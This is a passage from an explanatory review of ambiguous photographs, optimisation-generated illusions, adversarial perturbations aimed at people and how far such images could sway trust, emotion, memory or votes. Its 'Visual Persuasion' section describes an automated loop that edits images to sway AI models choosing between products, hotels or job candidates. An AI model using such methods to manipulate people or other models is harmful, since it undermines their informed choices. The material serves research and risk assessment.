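How sharply people seem to divide also depends on how they give their answers. Gegenfurtner and colleagues had people match the colours on a calibrated screen and found a continuum, with the two camps differing mainly in how light the colours looked. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues also used colour matching but found three clusters (white and gold, blue and black, and blue and brown). Scientific American reports an experiment at the University of Southern California in which students' matches were spread along a continuum, but the words they used fell mostly into the two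 familiar pairs. A person who says "white" and another who says "blue" may therefore see colours that differ less than white and blue do.

### Do the colours switch?

In the 2015 study, 45% of the people who already knew the photograph said its colours had switched at some point since they first saw it. In Wallisch's survey, only about 1% said the dress switched colours or looked ambiguous when they first saw it. Wallisch and Karlovich use a similar figure to argue that most viewers are "locked in" to one interpretation.

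Most of this conflict arises because the researchers asked different questions. Someone who sees steady white and gold on Thursday and steady blue and black the following week counts as a switcher in the first study but not in the 1%. When Wallisch asked separately about changes since the first viewing, a minority reported one. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested 28 people after three to five days, and three gave a different answer. So the colours rarely flip during a single viewing, but they can change between viewings.

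Attention may be involved in these changes. Lafer-Sousa and Conway (2017) found in *#TheDress* that people who saw blue and black focused on a blue region, while people who saw white and gold focused on a golden one. Viewers tended to see the part they weren't attending to as colourless (black or white). This doesn't show whether moving attention changes the colours people see or whether people simply look at the part that seems colourful.

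### Grey shoes and white socks

Wallisch and Karlovich set out to make an ambiguous picture from scratch. They needed an object that could be almost any colour, so that viewers couldn't rely on memory, and chose Crocs, plastic clogs that came in 28 colours. They placed a pink pair and a mint-green pair on a black background, which gives no information about the light, and photographed each pair under light of roughly the opposite colour, so that the shoes reflected something close to grey.

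This works because the light reaching the camera is the light falling on the shoes multiplied by the fraction they reflect. Suppose the pink shoes reflect 90% of red light, 60% of green and 90% of blue, and a greenish light supplies 60 units of red, 90 of green and 60 of blue. The shoes then send 54 units of each colour to the camera, so they appear grey in the picture.

The pair then added plain white tube socks as a clue that some viewers would use and others wouldn't. In the same greenish light, a sock that reflects 90% of the light of each colour sends back 54 units of red, 81 of green and 54 of blue, so it looks pale green in the photograph. A viewer who assumes the socks are white can infer that the light is green, discount it and see pink shoes, while one who takes the socks to be green has no reason to correct for the light and sees grey shoes.

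The survey had usable responses from 5,762 participants. In pictures taken under ordinary light, about 98% named the colours of both pairs correctly, so neither their screens nor their eyesight caused serious confusion. Participants disagreed about all five pictures taken in coloured light.

| Picture | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Pink Crocs, first version | Grey or white, 43% |
| Pink Crocs, second version | Grey or white, 63% |
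| Pink Crocs, third version | Green or mint, 40% |
| Mint Crocs, first version | Beige or orange, 69% |
| Mint Crocs, second version | Beige or orange, 61% |

The third pink version divided people most evenly, with each of the four colour options getting more than 10% of the answers. People who saw its socks as white were over 12 times as likely as others to see the shoes as pink. The others were over four times as likely to see green shoes and more than twice as likely to see grey ones. People who wore white tube socks themselves were somewhat more likely to see white socks and pink shoes, which fits the idea that the assumption comes from experience, but this effect was much weaker.

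As with the dress, the survey alone can't establish the direction of causation. Someone who sees the shoes as pink may then infer that the socks are white. Wallisch and Karlovich acknowledge that a proper test would remove the socks or stop them from reflecting the coloured light.

The mint pictures also didn't fit the theory, which predicts that some people will see grey and others mint. Most people chose beige or orange. The pixels may have been too close to beige, or viewers may have corrected only partly for the light. The pair couldn't fully balance the colours with their dimmable LED strip and made small corrections in Photoshop.

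### Giving other objects the colours of the dress

Witzel and Toscani took a more direct route. They wrote an algorithm that transfers the colours of the dress to any photograph of an object with a lighter and a darker part, without using a network or a gradient. For a red and black jacket, it works like this:

1. It simplifies the dress's colours so that they all lie on one line between blue and yellow-brown. The photograph looks almost the same afterwards.
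2. It places the jacket's colours on a single line of their own.
3. It moves them onto the dress's line, reversing them if necessary so that the lighter part of the jacket becomes bluish and the darker part brownish.
4. It adjusts their average and spread to equal those of the dress.

The researchers processed pictures of a jacket, a tie, a quail's egg and a fish. To see whether viewers needed to recognise the object, they also used a small cut-out from a photograph of flip-flops that had already divided people online. In the laboratory, 70 students adjusted a disc to match the lighter and darker parts of each picture, ending with the dress.

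People disagreed about the new pictures much as they had about the dress. More importantly, each person tended to take the same side on both. The table gives the correlation between people's matches for each new picture and their matches for the dress, along with its square, the share of variation the two sets of matches have in common.

| Picture | Correlation with the dress | Shared variation |
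|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0.59 | 35% |
| Cut-out of flip-flops | 0.55 | 30% |
| Jacket | 0.54 | 29% |
| Fish | 0.40 | 16% |
| Egg | 0.25 | 6% |

A wish to be consistent is unlikely to explain these correlations. Nearly all the students had also named the dress's colours online, on average 12 days away from the laboratory session, and those answers were related to their matches for the new pictures.

The recipe worked less well for the egg and the fish. Most people called the lighter part of the fish blue, so there was less disagreement. Witzel and Toscani suggest several reasons, including the fish's lack of gloss and its translucent fins. Quail's eggs are typically white with brown spots, and knowing this may lead viewers to the same answer.

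The results suggest that a light bluish part, a dark brownish part and a realistic surface are enough to produce the effect, at least for fabrics. But blue and brown aren't essential, since the Crocs divide people along a pink-green axis. Jeong and Jeong (2021), in *Individual Differences in Colour Perception*, looked for what the controversial photographs have in common. In each, the object has two main colours that are both pale or dull and roughly opposite each other on the colour circle. Viewers can take either one for the tint of the light and the other for the object's real colour.

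### What the maker controls

The maker of such a picture can change how strongly it favours each interpretation, and so how a population divides. In the example of Anna and Ben, evidence of only 2 to 1 was enough to make Ben see what Anna saw. In a large group with many different priors, each increase in the evidence would change what a few more people see. The same pink shoes produced 43% grey answers in one version of the picture and 63% in another, and placing the dress in clear light changed most people's answers.

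Control over these disagreements is still rough. Wallisch and Karlovich could make pictures that people would disagree about, but they learned how the answers split only by asking thousands of people. The most common answer to the mint pictures wasn't one of the two colours the design called for.

The maker has much less control over which viewer sees what. Age and sex are poor predictors, and Wallisch found the effect of sex statistically unreliable. The best predictor is the same person's answer to a similar picture. Almost 90% of people who saw pink in the Crocs picture that divided viewers most evenly also saw pink in a well-known ambiguous photograph of a sneaker, compared with just over 10% of those who had seen green. Yet people's answers to the Crocs pictures barely predicted how they would see the dress, so a maker would have to test each viewer on a picture similar to the one they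 planned to use.

The alternative is to influence the viewer beforehand, as Witzel and colleagues did with their shaded and sunlit versions of the dress. The effect then depends largely on the first picture, and the evidence that it can change how people see the dress at all comes from 20 participants.

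## How do illusions and ambiguous pictures differ from worst-case perturbations?

The photographs of the dress and the Crocs divide viewers because the colour of the light in them is ambiguous. An adversarial attack tries to find the change to a particular photograph that would mislead people most, but nobody made these photographs that way. The table compares such photographs with classic illusions, the weak perturbations from standard networks and the strong ones from robust networks.

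| Picture | How people found it | Does it start from an ordinary image and stay close? | Do viewers err alike or split? | Can the maker choose what people see? | What more viewing time does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic illusion | Observation, trial and error | No, it is usually a pattern drawn for the purpose | Nearly all err alike | Only the direction of the error, such as lighter or longer | Usually nothing |
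| Ambiguous photograph | By accident, later by recipe | It may start from one, but with no limit on the change | They split | Roughly which answers compete, but hardly who gives which | Rarely changes the answer within one viewing |
| Weak perturbation from standard networks | Gradient search on several networks | Yes | They lean slightly the same way | Only the direction of the lean | Does not remove the lean |
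| Strong perturbation from a robust network | Gradient search on that network | It starts from one, but the change is visible | Most give the same new answer | Usually, among the animals tested | Little between 100 and 800 ms, in untargeted tests |

Classic illusions also differ from perturbations in what people get wrong. The review *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sorts illusions into those of colour and brightness, geometry, depth and motion, plus some that mix these. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because the discs around them differ in size. The viewer misjudges size but still sees two circles, whereas the perturbation experiments tried to change which object people saw.

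### What "worst case" means

The worst-case perturbation of a picture is the most damaging change within a size limit. For a picture x with the correct answer y, the damage it does is

D(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)

where L grows as the classifier gives y a lower probability. The maximum covers every change within the limit, including ones that nobody would think of trying. A gradient attack is a search for this maximum.

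Tests with random noise can miss a weakness that a computed pattern would expose. In the earlier example with equal slopes, the computed pattern had about 443 times the effect of random noise of the same strength. Suppose the right answer leads by 20 times the typical effect of that noise. Random noise would then overturn the answer less than once in 10⁸⁸ tries, so an experimenter would never see it happen. The computed pattern would overturn it at less than 5% of full strength.

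A striking illusion is evidence for a much weaker claim than the one that made adversarial examples famous:

- Illusion: there is a picture x that people misjudge.
- Worst-case vulnerability: for nearly every ordinary picture x, there is a change δ within the limit such that people misjudge x + δ.

The existence of an illusion doesn't imply that a given photograph has a misleading picture near it. Turning a holiday photograph into the Kanizsa triangle, for example, would mean replacing nearly every pixel.

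Failing to find a damaging change for people is also weak evidence that none exists. Each δ that an attacker tries gives a lower bound on D(x), so a more damaging one may still exist. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change within the allowed limit alters the answer, and they had done this for most test digits with the network that Tramèr and colleagues examined. Such a proof starts from the network's equations, and nobody has equations like these for a person.

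Ambiguous photographs also provide little evidence about the worst case because they already lie near a boundary between two interpretations. An attack has to move a clear picture of a dog all the way to the boundary with "cat", and the size of the perturbation measures that distance. With the dress, a small hint about the light may switch some viewers from one interpretation to the other, but this doesn't show how far an ordinary photograph is from its nearest boundary.

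### Searching on people directly

If networks are imperfect substitutes for people, researchers could run the search on people instead. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) did this in *MAME* for an easier problem, finding how much a picture can change before people notice. They used a robust network to define nine features, three each from its early, middle and late stages. A program could strengthen or weaken each feature, which gave 18 directions of change.

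On each trial, a viewer saw the original picture and an altered one in random order, then one of the two again, each for 200 ms, and had to say which it was. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. This procedure settles at the size of change where people are right about 71% of the time.

Eight people each completed 1,350 trials over two days, with the pictures at three distances from the point they were looking at. The 450 trials at each distance took 45 to 60 minutes. Testing each of the 196,608 numbers in a picture separately at that pace would take one viewer about two years without a break, and would miss the combinations of tiny changes that make computed perturbations powerful.

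Kamao and colleagues acknowledge that their 18 directions don't cover all the ways a picture can change. They needed a network to choose the directions, then used people's answers to determine how far to go in each one. Their results therefore depend less on the network than those of an ordinary transfer attack, but the method would not test a damaging direction that the network didn't suggest.

### Digits that divide two viewers

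The makers of the Crocs pictures could divide a crowd but couldn't decide which viewer would see which colour. Chen Wei, Chi Zhang and colleagues tried to do this with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They generated the digits with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. After each step, their program also nudged the picture along a gradient:

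next picture = denoised picture − γ · gradient of ℓ

Here γ sets the strength of the nudge, and ℓ is one of two losses the team designed. The first was lowest when a network gave two digits, such as 3 and 7, equal probability, and the second when one network answered "3" and another answered "7". The denoising kept the results looking like handwriting. To avoid meaningless scribbles, the team also used a network trained on people's answers to "Is this image a digit?"

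Of 400 people who took part online, 246 passed the attention checks. They judged 19,952 digits with no time limit, and about six people judged each one. For close to 80% of the pictures, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits, although people could choose any of the ten. The method therefore steered answers towards the intended pair, but it was less reliable at making people disagree. More than 35% of the pictures for 1 and 7 counted as dividing viewers, compared with less than 3% for 7 and 8.

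Even those figures rest on a lenient criterion. A picture counted as dividing people if the less popular of the two digits got at least 10% of the answers. With six answers per picture, one person is enough to meet that threshold, and that person may have pressed the wrong key.

The team then trained the networks further on everyone's answers, which made them about 20 percentage points better at predicting people's choices. Extra training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person. Accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people, so the differences between people were at least partly consistent.

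To test whether they could steer individuals, Wei and colleagues brought 18 people into the laboratory and fitted a network to each person's answers on 500 trials. They grouped these people into 18 pairs, with each person in two pairs. For each pair, they generated about 180 images of digits that one person's network classified as, say, "3" and the other's as "7". A trial succeeded if one person chose 3 and the other chose 7, even if their answers were the reverse of their networks' classifications.

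Successes were only 3 percentage points more common than with the earlier digits, but the share of successes in which each person chose the digit meant for them rose by 12 points. That share should have been about half before the networks were fitted to anyone, because nothing linked either digit to either person, so the rise would bring it to roughly 62%.

This is some control over who sees what, but not much, and the 62% applies only when the two people split between the intended digits. It's also unclear whether the pictures changed what people saw. If someone tends to answer "7" when unsure, the fitted network would reproduce that habit, and the team could then steer the person's answers without changing what the person saw.

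Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, extended the method to facial expressions. They generated 1,678 faces, each designed to fall between two of six emotions, such as anger and fear. They showed each face for 200 ms and kept the answers of 66 people. For nearly 80% of the faces, the two intended emotions together received more than 60% of the answers, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Fitting networks to individuals improved predictions by only 1 to 3.5 percentage points. Deng and colleagues used these networks to predict people's answers and left ways of influencing those answers to later research.

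These digits and faces combine features from different rows of the table. The researchers used gradients to find them, as they would to find a perturbation, but there was no clear original that viewers could misidentify. Like the dress, the pictures have competing answers, and the question is which viewers give which answer.

### Illusions made by optimisation

Optimisation can also produce classic illusions. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a network to generate backgrounds for two identical grey squares. A second network checked that each background resembled a real texture. The team then passed the whole picture through a stand-in for human vision, either an established model of brightness perception or a small network trained to remove blur and noise. Backgrounds scored well if the stand-in's output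 differed between the two squares.

Ten people judged 100 of these pictures on a calibrated screen. They chose the square meant to look lighter 69.5% of the time, saw no difference 22.8% and chose the other square 7.7%. The two stand-ins for human vision did about equally well.

When the researchers dropped the texture requirement and started from an untrained generator, it soon produced the same picture every time. This was a version of a textbook illusion, in which a grey square looks darker on a white background than on a black one. The search for the strongest effect could use any background. An adversarial attack on a photograph could not have produced this illusion, because the limit on the size of the perturbation would have kept the background almost unchanged.

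Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2022), in *On the synthesis of visual illusions using deep generative models*, argue that illusions are useful for testing models of vision because a picture that misleads people should have an equivalent effect on a good model. Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, found such an effect in diffusion models. When they ran one backwards, turning the picture of the two grey squares into noise, the square that looks lighter to people became lighter than the other. They used this effect to generate realistic scenes in which patches of identical colour look different, and confirmed the illusion with human viewers.

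A related approach replaces the network with an explicit theory of perception. *Visual Anagrams* (Geng, Park and Owens, 2023) describes how Chandra and colleagues designed illusions involving colour constancy, size and faces by computing gradients through a Bayesian model of human vision. This resembles a transfer attack in which the model stands in for the viewer, so the method can only find illusions that the model predicts.

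Ordinary pictures may contain patterns that can produce illusions, even if the pictures themselves mislead no one. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (2022) used a network that predicts how a scene will move. The network wrongly predicted motion in some parts of still photographs and paintings. The researchers cut out two of these parts and made a ring-shaped design from each. Five viewers tended to see one ring turning anticlockwise and the other clockwise. The researchers suggest that the surrounding scenery may suppress the effect in the original pictures. If so, how much an ordinary photograph must change to become an illusion depends on how much of that scenery has to be removed.

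### One image, two pictures

A hybrid image changes its content with viewing distance. As Geng and colleagues explain, Oliva, Torralba and Schyns introduced the method in 2006, blending the coarse structure of one picture, A, with the fine detail of another, B:

hybrid = blurred A + (B − blurred B)

From close up, people can see the fine detail and recognise picture B. If they step back from half a metre to five metres, everything looks a tenth of the size, the detail becomes too fine to see, and only picture A remains visible. Distance therefore matters more than extra viewing time. The maker chooses both pictures, and viewers at the same distance should largely agree on what they see.

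A visual anagram changes when someone flips, rotates or rearranges it. Geng and colleagues make these with a diffusion model. At each step, they turn the unfinished picture into each of its views vᵢ, ask the model what noise to remove so that the view matches its own description, turn the answers back and average them:

noise to remove = average over i of vᵢ⁻¹( model's estimate for vᵢ(x) and description i )

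One of their pictures shows waterfalls, a rabbit or a teddy bear, depending on the view, and the teddy bear's nose is also the rabbit's eye.

The method works only for transformations that leave the statistics of random noise unchanged, such as flips, shuffled pieces and inverted colours. Geng and colleagues tried to recreate the dress, using a change of white balance as the second view. Changing the white balance multiplies pixel values by a constant, which changes the strength of the noise, and the result was covered in spots. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) reports that conflicts between the views can produce rigid, unnatural blends, especially in faster models that use few denoising steps.

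Geng and colleagues suggest that their method can be seen as making adversarial examples against people. The comparison fits in one respect, since they use what a network has learned about images to control what people see. But a person who sees a rabbit in one view and a teddy bear in another is right both times. The same is true of hybrid images, so neither kind of picture is evidence of a mistake by the viewer. The anagram scores came from CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, and they are weaker evidence about human perception than viewers' answers would be.

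### Pictures that match only for a network

An ordinary perturbation changes a network's response a lot and the picture very little. A model metamer, by contrast, can look nothing like the original photograph, but the network responds to both in almost the same way.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers by starting from random noise and altering it until the activity at a chosen stage of a network matched the activity for a photograph:

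find x′ such that fₖ(x′) ≈ fₖ(x)

Here fₖ is the network's activity at stage k. Signals in these networks travel one way, so if two pictures match at one stage, they also match at every later stage and get the same label, though they can still differ at earlier stages. The network may have discarded more information by a later stage, which leaves more ways for a metamer matched there to look different.

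People sorted the metamers and the original photographs into 16 categories. For all ten standard networks tested, recognition fell as the metamers came from later stages and was near chance at the last stages. Many late metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture. People also couldn't understand late metamers from networks that recognise speech.

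People recognised metamers from robustly trained networks more often than those from other networks, though still much less often than the photographs. But among 25 robust networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have reliably more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, not statistically significant). A network can therefore become less sensitive to changes that people ignore and still miss differences that people find obvious.

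Feather and colleagues started their search from noise to sample the possible matches as broadly as they could. They did not look for the least recognisable match, so their metamers aren't worst cases. This makes the result more serious for the networks, because it suggests unrecognisable matches are common, at least among those a search from noise can reach. A worst-case attack, by contrast, may find a change so rare that it would never occur by chance.

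Metamers that people couldn't recognise tended to be unrecognisable to other networks too. Each network seems to be insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other networks. McNeal and Ratan Murty found similar quirks in what standard networks are sensitive to.

### Do networks share people's illusions?

According to Yang and colleagues, image classifiers trained only to recognise objects sometimes respond to illusions of brightness and size much as people do. *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid* (Sun and Dekel, 2021) tested a pattern of white discs that look partly black to people. In two classifiers, the internal response to the white discs was closer to the response to black discs than to the response to grey ones.

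Yang and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may arrive at similar shortcuts, such as exaggerating contrast at edges, because both have to extract useful information from limited input. They also point out that networks learn from photographs of the world that people see. Veerabadran and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why networks' perturbations influence people. But a network that shares a brightness illusion with people may still draw the boundary between cats and dogs differently.

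It's harder to tell whether models that combine vision and language share an illusion, because they may recognise a famous picture and give the expected answer. Researchers check for this with pictures that resemble a classic illusion but contain a real difference, such as two arcs of unequal length. People easily see that the arcs differ. Yang and colleagues report that early models mistook nearly all such pictures for illusions, while GPT-4o, released in 2024, and DeepSeek-VL-7B did so about half the time. GPT-4o made more of these mistakes when the question began with words like "In this illusion". Much stronger models have since replaced both, so those error rates don't show how the models of late 2026 perform.

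## Could such images be used against people outside the laboratory?

To sway people outside a laboratory, an attacker would need a perturbation that works when people look at a picture normally, and that survives file compression and display on all kinds of screens. It would have to change something that matters, such as trust, fear or a choice between products. To be worth using, it would also have to achieve more than openly editing the picture. The table shows how far experiments on people have tested each requirement.

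| Requirement | Weak perturbations from standard networks | Strong perturbations from robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Works at ordinary viewing times | Yes, with no time limit | Largely, between 100 and 800 ms |
| Works on different screens | Yes, on participants' own computers, but phones were excluded | Yes, in online experiments |
| Survives compression by websites | Apparently untested | Apparently untested |
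| Changes trust, fear or choices | Untested | Untested |
| Beats open editing | Untested | Beats a faint blend of two photographs, but untested against free editing |

### What compression would do

JPEG, the usual format for photographs online, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is larger for most of the finer patterns because people see those less well. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the strength of any pattern can change by at most 8 × ε, or 16 when ε = 2.

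In the example settings published with the JPEG standard, the rounding step for brightness is 16 units for the coarsest pattern and 99 for the finest, so most of a faint perturbation's fine detail would disappear. Changes to the coarser patterns have a better chance of surviving, as do the bolder shapes that robust networks produce. Elsayed and colleagues cite work in which perturbations still fooled networks after being photographed, but networks respond to much weaker traces than people do. To find out whether the effect on people survives, someone would have to upload perturbed pictures to a social media site, download them again and test those versions on people.

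### The retouched politician

Elsayed and colleagues warned in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make them look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy, and so affect an election. Their experiment used only images of animals and vegetables.

Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the concern in 2023 and were more explicit about the gap between their experiments and practical use, which they had not tested. Their results suggested that an attack might make a politician's photograph look slightly more like a cat or a dog, but they left open whether one could make the politician look more trustworthy. They were concerned mainly because software can produce such perturbations automatically in huge numbers, and because viewers may dismiss them as noise.

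The same year, Gaziv and colleagues warned that malicious actors might become better able to "subtly and non-consensually disrupt the perception of humans". They too had tested only animal categories. They also hoped for benefits such as faster learning, which Talbot and colleagues later demonstrated with images of moths and skin lesions.

### Aiming at trust, emotion and memory

A network can't read a person's honesty from a photograph, but it can learn to predict what viewers will think. In 2022, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, collected just over a million ratings of about 1,000 computer-generated faces on 34 attributes, including "trustworthy" and "electable". Their image generator represents each face as a list of 512 numbers, z. For each attribute, the researchers fitted a list of weights w that predicts the average rating from those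 numbers. To make a face look more trustworthy, they move it in the direction of the weights and generate the picture again:

new face = generator(z + β · w)

A face can be edited by a chosen amount to change the impression it makes. This works on real photographs, but it changes the face itself. People tend to trust faces with large eyes or upturned lips, for example, so a politician edited to look more trustworthy might appear to smile. Impressions are also hard to change one at a time. Ratings of trustworthiness and dominance had a correlation of −0.81, so the same edit would probably make the politician look less dominant.

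Changing an impression doesn't necessarily change what people do. Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor’s perceived level of trustworthiness*, animated computer-generated faces designed to look very trustworthy or very untrustworthy. In a first experiment, 100 people rated the two kinds clearly differently. In a second, 199 people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right while a face from a new set told them "left" or "right". How trustworthy the face looked had no detectable effect on how often people followed its advice, although this manipulation was far stronger than any faint perturbation. However, earlier research found that people follow trustworthy-looking advisers more when the choice is a matter of preference, which is closer to voting.

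The clearest comparison between subtle and visible edits concerns emotion. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) wanted to make social media pictures less exciting so that people would spend less time online. They trained a network on people's emotional ratings of 20,460 pictures and used it to guide three kinds of edit. Two changed only colour, contrast or style, while the third used a diffusion model and could change what the picture showed.

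All three kinds of edit moved the network's predictions towards a calm, neutral response. But when 56 people rated the pictures, only the diffusion edits had that effect on them. The colour and style edits did not reliably make the pictures less exciting, and people thought those pictures looked worse. The diffusion edits made obvious changes. People in the photographs looked older, wore more clothing or had different expressions, and sometimes their skin tone changed.

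Gebhardt and colleagues then gave 182 people a feed of original, greyscale or diffusion-edited pictures. Neither reported emotions nor time spent in the feed differed reliably between the edited and original versions. Among people who left the feed before time ran out, those who saw edited pictures left sooner than those who saw the originals, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and greyscale pictures had about the same effect.

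Memory is easier to influence. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used a network that predicts memorability to alter computer-generated pictures, then showed people a long series of pictures, each for 600 ms, and tested whether they noticed when one appeared again. The odds of noticing a repeat were roughly twice as high for the most memorable version of a picture as for the least memorable. These edits were also visible, and tended to enlarge and centre the subject, brighten the colours and remove clutter. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) describes similar edits to photographs of teapots, scored with a prediction model instead of tests of people's memory.

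Researchers have used networks to change people's impressions, feelings and memory, but anyone could see the edits by comparing the images with the originals. Nobody appears to have published the experiment needed to test the 2018 and 2023 warnings, in which a faint perturbation makes a real person's photograph look more or less trustworthy.

### Why hide the edit?

Viewers rarely see the original beside the edited version. In the memorability study, people were no better at distinguishing real photographs from heavily altered generated pictures than from unaltered ones. A large edit can therefore go unnoticed, so there is much less reason to use a faint one.

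Visible edits also work well. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic method for finding what sways AI models that choose between products, houses, hotels or job candidates. An image editor alters a photograph, a model compares the versions and explains its preference, and another model turns the explanation into new editing instructions. The process repeats until the picture stops improving. The object has to stay the same, but its surroundings can change. The edits added plants and warm lighting to hotels, showed houses at twilight with lush gardens, and put job candidates in business clothes.

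The edits also swayed the 154 people who took part. In comparisons between different versions of the same kind of picture, people chose originals about 30% of the time and the final versions 62 to 68% of the time. The first step, a plain instruction to make the picture more appealing, produced most of the gain, raising the rate to 56 to 62%. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, such as preferring a hotel room with better furniture. Even so, an attacker with an ordinary image editor can expect a much larger effect than the two points found with the faintest perturbations.

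An attacker also doesn't need a real photograph. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews findings that people often mistake AI-generated faces for real ones and may judge them more trustworthy than real faces.

A faint perturbation would have an advantage mainly when someone checks the picture against the original, as a news agency might. Even then, software that compares the two files would find the change immediately.

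### What a 52% effect amounts to

In the 2023 paired comparisons, people chose the version perturbed towards the named class 52% of the time at ε = 2. To detect such an effect with 80% power, meaning that four out of five such experiments would find it, researchers need about

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.4996) / 0.02 ]² ≈ 4,900 trials

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula assumes the trials are independent. Someone who judged 20 pairs a day would need about eight months to judge that many.

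The same effect could add up across a large population. If a million people each chose between two options and would otherwise split evenly, raising one option's share to 52% would give it 520,000 choices instead of 500,000, and a lead of 40,000.

This calculation assumes that the perturbation affects a real choice as much as it affected the experimental one, which is doubtful. In the experiment, the perturbation was the only useful difference between the two pictures, and participants knew from the question (for example, which looked more like a cat) what to look for. Voters know the candidates' parties, records and opinions, and shoppers can see prices. Voters and shoppers also usually see one version of a photograph, whereas the participants compared two versions perturbed in different directions.

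Even if a perturbation did affect votes directly, most of the voters it acted on would not be evenly divided between the candidates. A rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations in the evidence people use to answer. The table shows what the same shift would do to voters who already lean towards the other candidate.

| Lead of the other candidate in each voter's mind | Share choosing the favoured candidate, before and after | Extra votes per million |
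|---|---|---|
| None | 50% to 52% | 20,000 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.28% to 2.56% | 2,800 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.135% to 0.159% | 240 |

Some elections are close enough for a few thousand votes to matter, so even a small effect on voters could do harm. But the experiment measured how people answer a question about cats, and we can't calculate from its results how a photograph affects votes or purchases.

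### Brief flashes as persuasion

People have worried about being secretly influenced by pictures since 1957, when the American market researcher James Vicary announced an experiment in a New Jersey cinema. He said he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" for 1/3,000 of a second during films, and that popcorn sales had risen by about 58% and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. He never produced usable data, and in 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little to draw conclusions. The flashes he claimed to have used were far shorter than the 13 ms exposures in the experiments on rapid picture streams.

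A Canadian broadcaster tried the idea in 1958 by flashing "Phone now" 352 times during a television programme. Calls did not increase. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, hundreds wrote in and none got it right, though many said they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the cinema.

Controlled experiments have since found small effects under narrow conditions. In 2006, the psychologist Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea brand for 23 ms at a time during a visual task. Thirsty participants then chose that brand more often than a control group did, while those who weren't thirsty were hardly affected. A 2011 follow-up found that the method worked mainly on people who didn't already drink the brand regularly. A briefly flashed name may therefore influence a choice that someone is already about to make.

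The influence can also be very short-lived. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues showed in 1996 that a hidden word can affect how people sort the next word they see, but the effect vanished when the gap between the two words exceeded about a tenth of a second. Political advertising would need an effect that lasts until election day. In a 2008 study closer to political advertising, the psychologists Joel Weinberger and Drew Westen reported that flashing the word "RATS" made people rate an unfamiliar candidate more negatively. But they measured opinions immediately, and voters know more about most real candidates.

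Veerabadran and colleagues cite research on priming, in which one stimulus influences the response to a later one, as evidence that people can be influenced without knowing why. Some of the best-known priming results have failed to replicate. In a 1996 experiment, people walked away more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with automatic timing and found no effect. In a second experiment, they found slower walking only when the experimenters expected it. This failure is a reason to distrust large claims about unnoticed influences on behaviour, though it doesn't refute the experiments with hidden flashes, because the words in these studies were visible.

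People can look at a perturbed photograph for as long as they like, unlike a hidden flash. They may see the perturbation without noticing that it affects their judgement.

### Pictures that cause seizures

Flashing images on a screen are a proven way to injure people. About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing light can trigger a seizure. The flashes make large groups of cells in the visual cortex fire together, and in susceptible people this activity can spread. Rates between 3 and 30 flashes a second are the most dangerous. Still images of high-contrast stripes can also trigger seizures in some people.

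On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television included a few seconds of red and blue frames alternating about 12 times a second. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, though not all of them had had seizures. That was an accident, but people have since used flashing images to try to cause seizures. In 2016, someone sent the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, a flashing image on Twitter with a message saying that he deserved a seizure, and he had one. In 2019, attackers posted flashing images to followers of the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity.

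The victim of this kind of attack sees the flashes correctly, and the harm comes from the brain's physical response to them. The attacker doesn't need a neural network, gradients or knowledge of how people recognise objects. The effect is severe in a small group and absent in nearly everyone else, whereas a weak perturbation might slightly shift the answers of a large population. Because the dangerous features are simple, software can check for them. Web accessibility guidelines advise against more than three flashes in any second, unless the flashes are small or faint enough. Writing a comparable rule for perturbations would require knowing which ones affect people.

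### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But it covers a technique only if the aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

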